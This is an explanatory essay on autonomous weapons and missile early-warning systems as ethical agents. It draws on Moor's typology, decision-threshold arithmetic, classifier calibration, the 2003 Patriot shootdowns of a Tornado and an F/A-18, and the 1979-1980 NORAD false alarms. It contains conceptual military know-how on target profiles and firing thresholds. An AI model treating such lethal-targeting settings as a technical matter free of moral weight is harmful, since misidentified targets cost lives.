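# Autonomous Weapons and Early-Warning Systems as Ethical Agents: The Case for Review Before Use

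## What does it mean to call a weapon or warning system an ethical agent?

Armed forces use machines to watch for attacks, sort intelligence and, in a few roles, fire without waiting for a person. Engineers and officers settle much of what these machines will do long before any fighting starts. For example, they decide how confident a radar detection must be before it triggers an alarm, or what an object must look like before a gun fires at it. These settings are moral choices as well as technical ones because they can determine who lives and who dies. Since the 2000s, philosophers of technology have asked whether a machine built on such choices counts as an ethical agent and, if so, in what sense.

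An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on ships to shoot down incoming missiles, does this when its crew sets it to automatic. An *early-warning system* consists of the sensors, computers and crews that detect a possible attack, especially by missiles, and report it to those who decide on a response. In a missile-warning network, satellites detect the heat of a launch, ground radars track whatever rises over the horizon, and officers judge whether the signals indicate an attack. A *decision-support system* is software that proposes targets, assessments or actions to a person who formally decides. For example, a program might rank possible targets for an intelligence officer without firing any weapon itself.

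Writers do not always draw these lines in the same place. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, first classes the Phalanx as merely "automatic" because nothing between the stimulus and the shot amounts to an evaluation. A few pages later, he lists it among semi-autonomous weapons because, after a human activates it, it searches, tracks, engages and checks for a kill. Both descriptions fit the weapon. Defining autonomy by function avoids this disagreement, since a weapon is then autonomous if nobody has to act between activation and the shot, however simple its mechanism.

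Soldiers and engineers describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person is *in the loop* when the machine waits for approval before each attack, *on the loop* when the machine proceeds by itself while someone watches and can stop it, and *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene after activation. A target-recommending program and a missile-warning network that only informs a leader's decision both keep a human in the loop. The crew of a Phalanx in automatic mode is on the loop. A person who is able to act may still lack the time or knowledge to act well.

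Whatever the arrangement, the law of war applies to the people who plan and carry out an attack. The rule of *distinction* requires them to direct attacks only at military targets, never at civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of *precautions in attack* requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. As Bellaby points out, such rules mostly set limits and leave the rest to human judgement. No treaty gives a number for how sure an attacker must be that a blip is a missile, so somebody has to choose one in advance for an automatic system.

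### Moor's four kinds

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed the vocabulary that most of this literature uses. He set out four kinds of ethical agent in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) and restated them in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007).

An *ethical-impact agent* is one whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in Qatar's camel races. The consequences can turn from good to bad even if the machine doesn't change. Moor's example is a program with the millennium bug. The program stores years as two digits, so it compares dates correctly through 1999 and wrongly afterwards.

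An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. Moor's examples include cockpit devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground or on course to hit another aircraft, and cash machines, which must pay out the right sum and often limit daily withdrawals. A cash machine is designed to behave as an honest clerk would, though it has no concept of honesty. Moor calls this "a kind of built in virtue" and says that vice can be built in too. For example, a computer that sends spam because of a virus is an implicit unethical agent.

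*Explicit ethical agents* can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, process it, and work out what to do when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, they act from ethics and not merely according to it. His examples had to be fictional or hypothetical: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act, and a future disaster-relief robot that might decide whom to help first after a hurricane. A *full ethical agent* can make ethical judgements over a wide range of situations and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example, and Moor doubted that robots would become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, "if at all".

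Anderson and Anderson (2011) summarised Moor's 2006 paper in their *Introduction* to a collection on machine ethics, but started one level lower, with "normative agents". These are machines that people can judge by how well they do their job, such as keeping an aeroplane on course. A few lines later, they class the automatic pilot as an implicit ethical agent because passengers' lives depend on it. The same device can belong to both categories because Moor's kinds are more ways of assessing a machine than types of machine. Moor accepted that a single agent can be of more than one type and that the difference between implicit and explicit may be a matter of degree. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, the roboticist Alan Winfield judges the step from ethical impact to implicit ethics fairly small, the next one much bigger, and the last a "huge gulf".

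### A warning network, a ship's gun and a target list

A missile-warning network has ethical effects because a false alarm could help start a nuclear war and a missed attack would leave a population without warning. If its designers require satellites and radars to agree before a warning goes up the chain, they have built in a safety rule, as the designers of a cockpit alarm do, and the network is to that extent an implicit ethical agent. The decision threshold, the level of confidence at which the system or its crew acts, is harder to classify. An engineer can treat it purely as a matter of performance, but whoever sets it is also choosing which of two mistakes to risk, and on whose behalf, because with the same sensors a lower threshold catches more real attacks but produces more false alarms.

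The ship's gun protects the crew and endangers anything it mistakes for a missile. Its designers can build in restraint by limiting its targets to fast objects heading toward the ship, or by preventing it from firing in the direction of its own ship. As with Moor's millennium bug, a gun whose settings do little harm on the open ocean may become dangerous near a busy air route, even if no one has changed its code.

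A program that recommends targets affects people through the actions of those who use its recommendations. Bellaby distinguishes a "personality strike", an attack on a known individual, from a "signature strike", in which the United States attacks unidentified people because their behaviour matches a pattern it links to militancy. When a program scores people against such a pattern, the order of its list affects who is attacked. Its makers may have programmed it to leave out hospitals and schools. They may also have trained it on skewed records, and Bellaby warns that machine learning can magnify the bias in its data while making the result look neutral. Such bias would be a fair military example of Moor's built-in vice.

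None of these three cases requires the machine to have a mind. The possible harm is reason enough to examine them. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor's later, popular version of the argument, applies this point directly to weapons, citing the use of Predator drones and "battle bots" around civilians as a reason why robot ethics "simply cannot be avoided".

Moor thought that engineers who aimed only at implicit ethical agents would be settling for too little. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) classes most current AI as implicit because its moral behaviour comes from hard-coded safety constraints. That describes a ship's gun well but is less accurate for large language models, which owe much of their behaviour to training and can at least set out competing moral considerations in words.

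### Unable to break the rule

"Built into the design" is a loose test, since almost every machine has some safety feature. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, offer a stricter one, which they present as following Moor: an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it lacks the ability to violate it. A toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned, not attempted murder, and this would be true even if it could also give intelligent advice. They disagree with Moor's method of telling implicit from explicit agents, which is to look at how the machine reasons. They object that modern systems are too opaque for this, and they want a test that an outside observer can apply.

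Their formal version takes one situation at a time. Let A be all the actions open to the machine, P those that an outside ethical standard permits, M those that the machine treats as permitted, and D those that would count as a defect because the manufacturer has promised they will not happen. No permitted action may count as a defect. The machine is implicitly ethical if

- everything in M is also in P;
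- every action outside M is in D;
- the actions in M are all ethically on a par, so that no moral choice remains among them.

An explicitly ethical machine, by contrast, sorts its options along ethical lines. If it permits one action, it permits every other that is equally good, and it never groups a right action with a wrong one. It must also be able to do something outside P that is not in D, so it can do wrong without being broken. A machine therefore cannot be both kinds at once. If M lies wholly inside P, anything outside P is also outside M and counts as a defect, so the machine cannot do wrong while in working order.

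This is tidier than Moor's account, with its degrees and overlaps, and it is useful in practice because we can ask which rule the machine is unable to break, and in which situation. Suppose a mechanical stop keeps a ship's gun from firing into its own superstructure. The gun is implicitly ethical with respect to that rule, and a shot into the bridge is a defect. The most important rule, though, is that the gun must not fire on a civilian aircraft. A gun that sorts objects by speed and course is not implicitly ethical with respect to this rule, because it can break the rule while working exactly as its makers specified. It is not explicitly ethical either, because it does not sort its targets by whether they are civilian. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues discuss a similar household case, a robotic floor cleaner whose maker cannot guarantee that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. They conclude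 that the owner has to supervise the cleaner unless it can reason about toddlers.

The legal consequences also differ. If an implicit agent breaks its rule, courts can hold its maker liable under ordinary product liability law. An explicit agent's failure is not proof of a defect, and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think courts would need to apply something closer to a standard of due care to the machine's own behaviour.

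The scheme has weaknesses. It depends heavily on what the manufacturer chooses to promise, and it doesn't define autonomy, which the explicit kind of ethical agent requires. For now, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept people's inability to predict or control a machine as evidence of autonomy, but in a weapon that inability is a reason for alarm.

Other philosophers distinguish implicit from explicit ethical agents by what the program contains. For Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves toward the fewer, because its program represents maximising happiness as right, is already a crude explicit agent. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues say that a machine which merely maximises over a given table of values is only an implicit one. The two groups disagree about the "ethical governor", military research by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, which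 holds a robot weapon to constraints taken from the laws of war. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues class a vehicle fitted with it as implicit, while Formosa and Ryan count it as an early explicit agent limited to one domain. We therefore learn very little from a maker's claim to have built an "ethical" weapon until we know which violations the design rules out and which it only makes less likely.

### Agency without a mind, and without blame

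In Moor's scheme, calling a machine an "agent" does not imply that it is conscious or can be blamed. Only full ethical agents have the features people usually require before blaming someone. Other machines can still cause a death, as a failed brake can, and Moor's remedy is to repair them.

Some philosophers would still prefer another word. Formosa and Ryan remark that "agent" makes little sense for a kettle that burns your hand, although the kettle passes Moor's weakest test, and Brey (2014) proposes calling artefacts "moral factors" instead. The worry is partly about blame. Czyszczoń reports computer scientist Joanna Bryson's argument that talk of machine agency shifts blame from designers to the supposed autonomy of the algorithm. An interviewee in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010) wanted to keep the word "artificial" in view for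 a similar reason, so that people remember their own part in shaping these systems.

Bellaby applies this worry to weapons by distinguishing between acting autonomously and having autonomy. A machine acts autonomously when it runs without oversight inside a framework that someone else has set. To have autonomy, it would need to reflect on that framework and be free to reject it, as a soldier can refuse an unjust order. In Bellaby's view, machine learning does not give a machine this freedom, because a trained system can extrapolate to situations that no programmer foresaw, but only within limits that other people chose. Autonomous weapons are therefore not full ethical agents. But their complexity makes it look as if the machine decided, which creates the illusion that its operators are shielded from responsibility for the harm.

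If the machine cannot bear that responsibility, people must. Bellaby assigns it according to whether someone had a duty of care, what they knew or should have known, and how far they helped to cause the result. By these criteria, programmers bear some responsibility, and commanders and senior policymakers bear the most. One person's share does not reduce another's. These people are then responsible for strikes they could neither control nor reasonably predict, which Bellaby takes as a reason not to use such weapons at all. Others conclude that nobody can fairly be held responsible for such strikes, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Bellaby adds that a machine with real autonomy would not solve the problem, since it might disagree with its owners about whom to attack.

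The argument fits some systems better than others. Bellaby regards the soldier who presses the launch button as causally insignificant, which is plausible for a weapon that nobody can recall but much less so for a ship's gun, whose crew can order it to hold fire. The standard for autonomy is also very high, and a critic could reply that upbringing and training set a framework for soldiers too. But the claim about the shield holds even under a lower standard, and it applies to more than weapons. An officer who passes on a false missile warning can truthfully say that the computer reported an attack, even though somebody chose the threshold at which it would do so.

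## How does an autonomous weapon decide what to attack?

An autonomous weapon selects a target by measuring signals and comparing them with criteria that people set in advance. A sensor first picks up a signal, such as a radar echo, a camera image or another radar's transmissions. Detection software separates possible objects from background noise. Tracking software joins successive detections into a single path and estimates the object's speed, height and heading. Classification software then compares the track or image with a *target profile*, the description that an object must match before the weapon attacks it. If the match passes the decision threshold, the weapon fires or steers itself into the target. Some weapons then check whether they have destroyed the target and fire again if they haven't.

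A mistake at one step carries over to the next. If the tracking software joins two unrelated echoes into one path, the classifier receives the speed and course of an object that doesn't exist. The classifier may then apply its profile correctly and still cause a wrongful attack.

### Four weapons that use this sequence

The Phalanx gun can run the whole sequence by itself against anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute and empties its 1,550-round magazine in about 20 seconds. Because its intended targets include aircraft, a crew that leaves it on automatic near friendly planes relies on other settings to exclude them. The current version also has a camera and control stations that let operators identify a target by eye before the gun fires, according to *Last line of defense*, published by its maker, RTX.

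The Patriot, a US Army system of radars, computers and missile launchers, shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with it for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Few harmless objects fly that high, and commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted enormous risks. The Patriot works in lower, more crowded air, and the Army's first guidance, in 1984, was not to use automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War anyway, because Iraq's Scud missiles came too fast for people to control each step.

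The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its target profile is a radar transmission, and it dives onto the source. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) groups it with weapons that make the final selection within limits that designers and operators have already chosen. The profile is narrow, and an ordinary house or car will never match it. But it contains nothing about people who may be near the radar. Somebody has to consider them before launch, and they may move while the weapon is circling.

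In Ukraine, Russian jamming can cut the radio link between an attack drone and its pilot, so Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that guide the drone over the final stretch without a pilot. Wood and colleagues cite one manufacturer, TAF Drones, which advertises precise targeting even when the link is lost or the target is moving. This sales claim does not establish how often the drone hits the wrong vehicle. Whether such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on who selected the target. A person made the selection if the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and the software only follows it, but the drone selects and attacks by itself if the software looks for a new target after the link fails.

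People can limit where each of the four weapons operates and for how long. Besides keeping the weapon away from towns, these limits affect how strongly a match with the profile indicates a real target. A radar track that probably indicates a missile over the open ocean is much weaker evidence of one near an air route. Time limits matter for the same reason, since an area that was empty at launch may not be empty an hour later.

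### The threshold rule

How sure should a weapon be before it attacks? Decision theory gives a simple answer once someone has put a cost on each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the object is hostile, *W* the cost of a wrongful attack, and *M* the cost of a missed threat. An attack is wrongful with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*. Attacking is the cheaper option when

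(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*

Adding *pW* to both sides gives *W* < *p*(*W* + *M*), so the rule is to attack when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Suppose first that a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed threat, with *W* = 9 and *M* = 1. The threshold is 9/10, or 0.90. This might suit a weapon hunting a supply truck that it could find again tomorrow. Now suppose that *W* = 20 and *M* = 200, as the designers of a ship's gun might judge if one missile could kill most of the crew. The threshold is 20/220, or about 0.09. With the same classifier and the same objects, the two weapons behave very differently:

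| Probability that the object is hostile | *W* = 9, *M* = 1 (threshold 0.90) | *W* = 20, *M* = 200 (threshold 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Attack | Attack |
| 0.50 | Hold fire | Attack |
| 0.10 | Hold fire | Attack |
| 0.05 | Hold fire | Hold fire |

In the third row, nine out of ten objects are harmless, yet the second weapon attacks them all, because the expected penalty is 0.9 × 20 = 18 for attacking and 0.1 × 200 = 20 for holding fire. Its designers set a higher penalty for a wrongful attack than the first weapon's designers did (20 against 9), but it is still less restrained, because only the ratio of *W* to *M* affects the threshold.

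No sensor can measure *W* or *M*. Someone has to make a moral judgment, such as whether the passengers of a passing airliner count for as much as the ship's crew. Engineers may never write these values down, but an outsider who knows the threshold *t* can work out their ratio, because any threshold implies that *W*/*M* = *t*/(1 − *t*). At a threshold of 0.50, the two mistakes count as equally bad, and at 0.99, a wrongful attack counts as 99 times worse than a missed threat.

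The rule is a simplification. It puts every kind of harm on one scale and assumes that a correct attack does no harm, although such an attack may kill bystanders. It also allows only two actions, when a crew can often wait for another radar sweep. Waiting helps a lot if the next few seconds are likely to show what the object is, but very little if the object will hit the ship first. The legal rule of precautions still applies, however low the calculated threshold is.

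### When a confidence score is not a probability

The rule needs *p*, but a classifier produces a score. The score is *calibrated* if it matches the real frequencies, so that about 90% of the objects scored at 0.90 are hostile. A score that is well calibrated on a test range can be badly wrong in a war, partly because hostile objects may be much rarer in the war than on the range.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, and Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. A classifier that recognised every missile but mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile would have produced nine correct alarms and 41 false ones. The probability that any given alarm was a missile would have been 9/50, or 0.18, even though the classifier was 99.9% accurate overall. To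 raise that probability to 0.90, it could have produced only one false alarm in the entire campaign. The real problem was harder, because about 60 batteries were watching the same sky and, by the panel's estimate, could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

Error rates also change with conditions. UPI (2003) described a 1988 exercise called Green Flag, in which the military jammed radio and IFF ("identification friend or foe"). IFF sends a coded query to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. When friendly jets strayed into zones reserved for missiles, Patriot batteries "fired on" them 50% of the time. With IFF working again, they did so 6% of the time. The figures cover crews and machines together, so they don't measure the calibration of the software alone. But a confidence score based on the 6% condition would be far too high under jamming.

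Many image classifiers have a related weakness. They must divide their confidence among a fixed set of categories, so they can give a high score to an object unlike anything in their training data. The maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, says it trained the software on more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate would be less than ten hours of film at cinema speed. This is a crude measure, since well-chosen stills can show more variety than continuous footage. It matters more whether the images included smoke, snow, wrecked vehicles and civilian trucks. Statistical testing can expose gaps in the training data, but only for conditions that the testers think to include.

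### The RAF Tornado, 23 March 2003

Armed forces still mistake their own side's aircraft for threats. In December 2024, the crew of the US cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook several American fighters for missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement and shot one down. According to The Durango Herald, investigators largely blamed sailors who were poorly trained and relied too much on technology. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that another American aircraft shot down an F-16 on 4 December 2026. Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 show in more detail how a machine's classification can lead to a friendly-fire death.

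In the first, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a night mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew launched a missile, which killed both airmen.

The RAF's board of inquiry identified the target profile as one of eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide and were therefore "very broad". A Tornado coming in to land matched them. The board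 thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. Like a low threshold, the broad criteria gave the battery more protection against missiles but put friendly aircraft at greater risk.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was the best option with hindsight, but it would have seemed the most dangerous to a crew who believed a missile was coming at them.

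Their other means of identification had also failed. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit instruments may not have shown it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was isolated, not that the machine fired by itself. People made the final decision, using a classification they had little means of checking.

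US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, reached a narrower conclusion. It attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it judged the rules too weak to stop a friendly aircraft from being mistaken for a missile. Both findings can be true, but the British one is more useful for preventing another shootdown because it identifies settings that someone could change.

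### The US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any further launch. According to Hawley, they put the launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. The system could then classify and select targets but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

Ten days later, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed. A Patriot battery reported one of the jets as an Iraqi missile, and a command centre designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery or the troops nearby. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The command centre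 ordered two missiles launched, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The article notes that Central Command's summary didn't explain how operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. The article doesn't say how long the crews had to decide.

According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars had created a false missile track, and the officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer meant only to prepare, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at once. Its missile, a newer type with its own radar seeker, found no ballistic missile where the track had been and homed on the F/A-18 instead. If this is right, the Patriot was acting as an autonomous weapon in the strict sense, and the last human action before the launch was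 to change the launchers' status, which nobody intended as an order to fire.

The two accounts conflict over whether anyone meant to launch. Hawley was writing 14 years later, but he had taken part in the Army's study of the shootdowns, and he explains what Central Command did not. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, supports his account of the false track. It describes how Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles.

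This kind of interference would also explain why the second report was so misleading. If two independent sensors each make a certain mistake 1 time in 100, they will both make it at once 1 time in 10,000. But if their errors share a cause, they may make the mistake together almost as often as either makes it alone. The crews treated the second battery's report as confirmation, but the same fault may have caused both reports.

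### Decisions made years earlier

*Machine Failing* traces much of the Patriot's trouble to the way the Army bought its software. Raytheon, the main contractor, won a contract in 1985 to modernise it and developed it in a fixed order, from requirements through design to testing. Soldiers could give their views only near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. Operational tests had shown that the system might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the flaw or added it to the crews' training. The ghost tracks were harder to foresee. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode because the software was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

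According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing after the shootdowns recommended that crews operate the Patriot manually, and reported that exercises had already shown it to be unreliable at identifying aircraft. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. It believed the Army had set up the Patriot for heavy missile attacks but used it where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. *Machine Failing* expresses less confidence in this remedy, because even expert crews would have had little time or information to overrule the computer.

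There is also a reasonable case for automatic fire. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. None of those missiles caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces. Including the two aircraft, the Patriots made 11 engagements, 82% of them against real missiles. That record would be too poor for a commander who required a 0.90 probability of a real missile for every shot and excellent for one who accepted 0.09, but 11 engagements are too few to establish a reliable rate.

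After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. In terms of the threshold rule, it gave so much weight to avoiding a wrongful attack that almost no evidence available to a crew would be enough to justify firing. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to obtain such approval. The order protected friendly pilots but left the troops below more exposed. It was never tested, because no more ballistic missiles came.

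## How does an early-warning system turn a signal into a launch decision?

A missile-warning network detects, tracks and classifies objects much as a Patriot battery does, but it then sends a report to people who can order a nuclear attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) describes how the American network worked. Computers compared the heat that a satellite detected with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches, and ground radars picked up the missile itself some minutes later. Heat and radar echoes depend on different physics, so a natural heat source that fools a satellite should not also fool a radar. The United States still requires both kinds of evidence before it treats a warning as a viable threat, according to Chambers, Warden and colleagues' *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons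 Employment* (2019), which the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote for Congress.

The satellites have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also pick up many things that are not attacks. Crews sort these out in conference calls. In 1980, there were three levels:

- A *missile display conference* linked duty officers at four command posts, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska and the Pentagon's command center.
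- A *threat assessment conference* added senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
- A *missile attack conference* added the president.

Between January 1979 and June 1980, crews held 3,703 routine display conferences, 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences. When Hart and Goldwater reported, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

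According to a 1977 White House table of these calls, a threat assessment conference was to become a missile attack conference immediately if NORAD assessed its confidence in an attack as medium or high. This step brought in the president, but the table gives no probability for either "medium" or "high". Only the president can order a launch. The Congressional Research Service (2024) cites General John Hyten, a former commander of US nuclear forces, who described his role as giving advice.

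### Thirty minutes, or much less

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructed the American response to a Russian land-based missile attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019):

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and call in any advisers they can reach |
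| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order, and the Pentagon authenticates and transmits it |
| 20–22 | Launch crews authenticate the order and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
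| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The president seems to have seven minutes to decide, but radar confirmation may not arrive until minute 15, which leaves only two minutes with both kinds of evidence. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives a similar estimate of two or three minutes at best.

A submarine can fire from much closer. By the late 1960s, US radars gave three to seven minutes' warning of a missile launched off the coast, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. If warning teams had the full seven minutes from detection and worked at the pace in Blair's timeline, they would report their confidence at minute 3. Staff might need until minute 8 to reach the president and the advisers, and the briefing would end at minute 9, two minutes after the missile had landed. Satellites can add some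 time by detecting the launch itself. But in October 1979, when a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile, White House aide William Odom got the call and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

Chambers and colleagues object to timelines that run straight from warning to launch. They correctly point out that a president can take as long as he or she likes, ask for more information or do nothing. But a president who waits past about minute 17 in Blair's timeline may lose the land-based missiles.

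### Launch on warning

*Launch on warning* means firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed. The reason is that missiles in silos cannot move out of the way. A Strategic Air Command history of 1968 called launch on warning "the best military answer" to submarine attacks on the silos, and the Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote the option into American war plans, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). Successive administrations have kept the ability to launch on warning while planning not to rely on it.

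The threshold rule for autonomous weapons, attack when *p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*), also applies to a nuclear launch. Here *p* is the probability that the attack is real, *W* is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and *M* is the harm of holding fire during a real attack. *M* is smaller than it first appears because a nuclear launch will not stop warheads already in flight, whereas a ship's gun can destroy an incoming missile. *M* therefore covers only what the country loses by having fewer missiles left afterwards, including any chance to destroy enemy weapons that have not yet been fired. If *W* is 1,000 times *M*, the president should be more than 99.9% sure before launching.

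Submarines make *M* smaller still, because an attacker cannot find them at sea and they could retaliate hours or days later. Chambers and colleagues conclude that even a president who received a false attack report would rarely have good reason to launch. They still want to keep the option, because an attacker who cannot count on destroying the silos has less reason to try. These two points are in tension, because the better the submarines can retaliate, the less the option of a prompt launch adds to deterrence and the harder it is to justify any added risk of a mistaken war. Chambers and colleagues judge that risk "extremely low" but don't estimate it.

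### How much does one alarm prove?

As in the Patriot calculation, even an accurate sensor gives mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack in a given period is 1 in 100,000, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods without one. Over 100 million periods, there would be 1,000 attacks. The sensor would catch 990 of them and produce about 100,000 false alarms.

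| What the crew sees | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 990 | 100,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent sensors give alarms | 980 | 100 | about 91% |
| Two sensors give alarms, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 980 | 50,000 | about 2% |

A second alarm is weak evidence of an attack if it shares the first one's errors, as the two Patriot reports of April 2003 may have done. Suppose a second sensor has a 0.99 probability of giving an alarm during an attack. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it has only a 0.001 probability of giving an alarm when the first gives a false one, so its alarm is 990 times as likely during an attack. If it repeats half of the first sensor's false alarms, that probability rises to 0.5 and the ratio falls to about two.

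The starting probability matters just as much. Suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 100. A single alarm then implies a 91% chance of a real attack, the same as two independent alarms in calm conditions. Warning crews are right to consider the international situation, and Chambers and colleagues list this among the safeguards. But the sensor is no more reliable in a crisis, and if officials overestimate the danger of war, they will also overestimate the chance that an alarm is real. Even 91% is far below the 99.9% required for a launch in the previous example.

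### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack to test the warning computers had somehow reached the live display. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but didn't get one because of a lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites detected no launches. Officers noticed these discrepancies within a minute because the other command posts received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers. By Brown's account, they had conclusively judged the warning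 false in less than six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

Other accounts are less reassuring. Another summary by the National Security Archive says that NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an "attack was underway". Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes.

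On 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. NORAD had no sign of any launch. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff had no display showing what the other command posts were receiving.

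Bomber crews started their engines, but within minutes all the command posts had decided the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers fit no plausible pattern of attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, engineers trying to reproduce the fault set off the same alarm.

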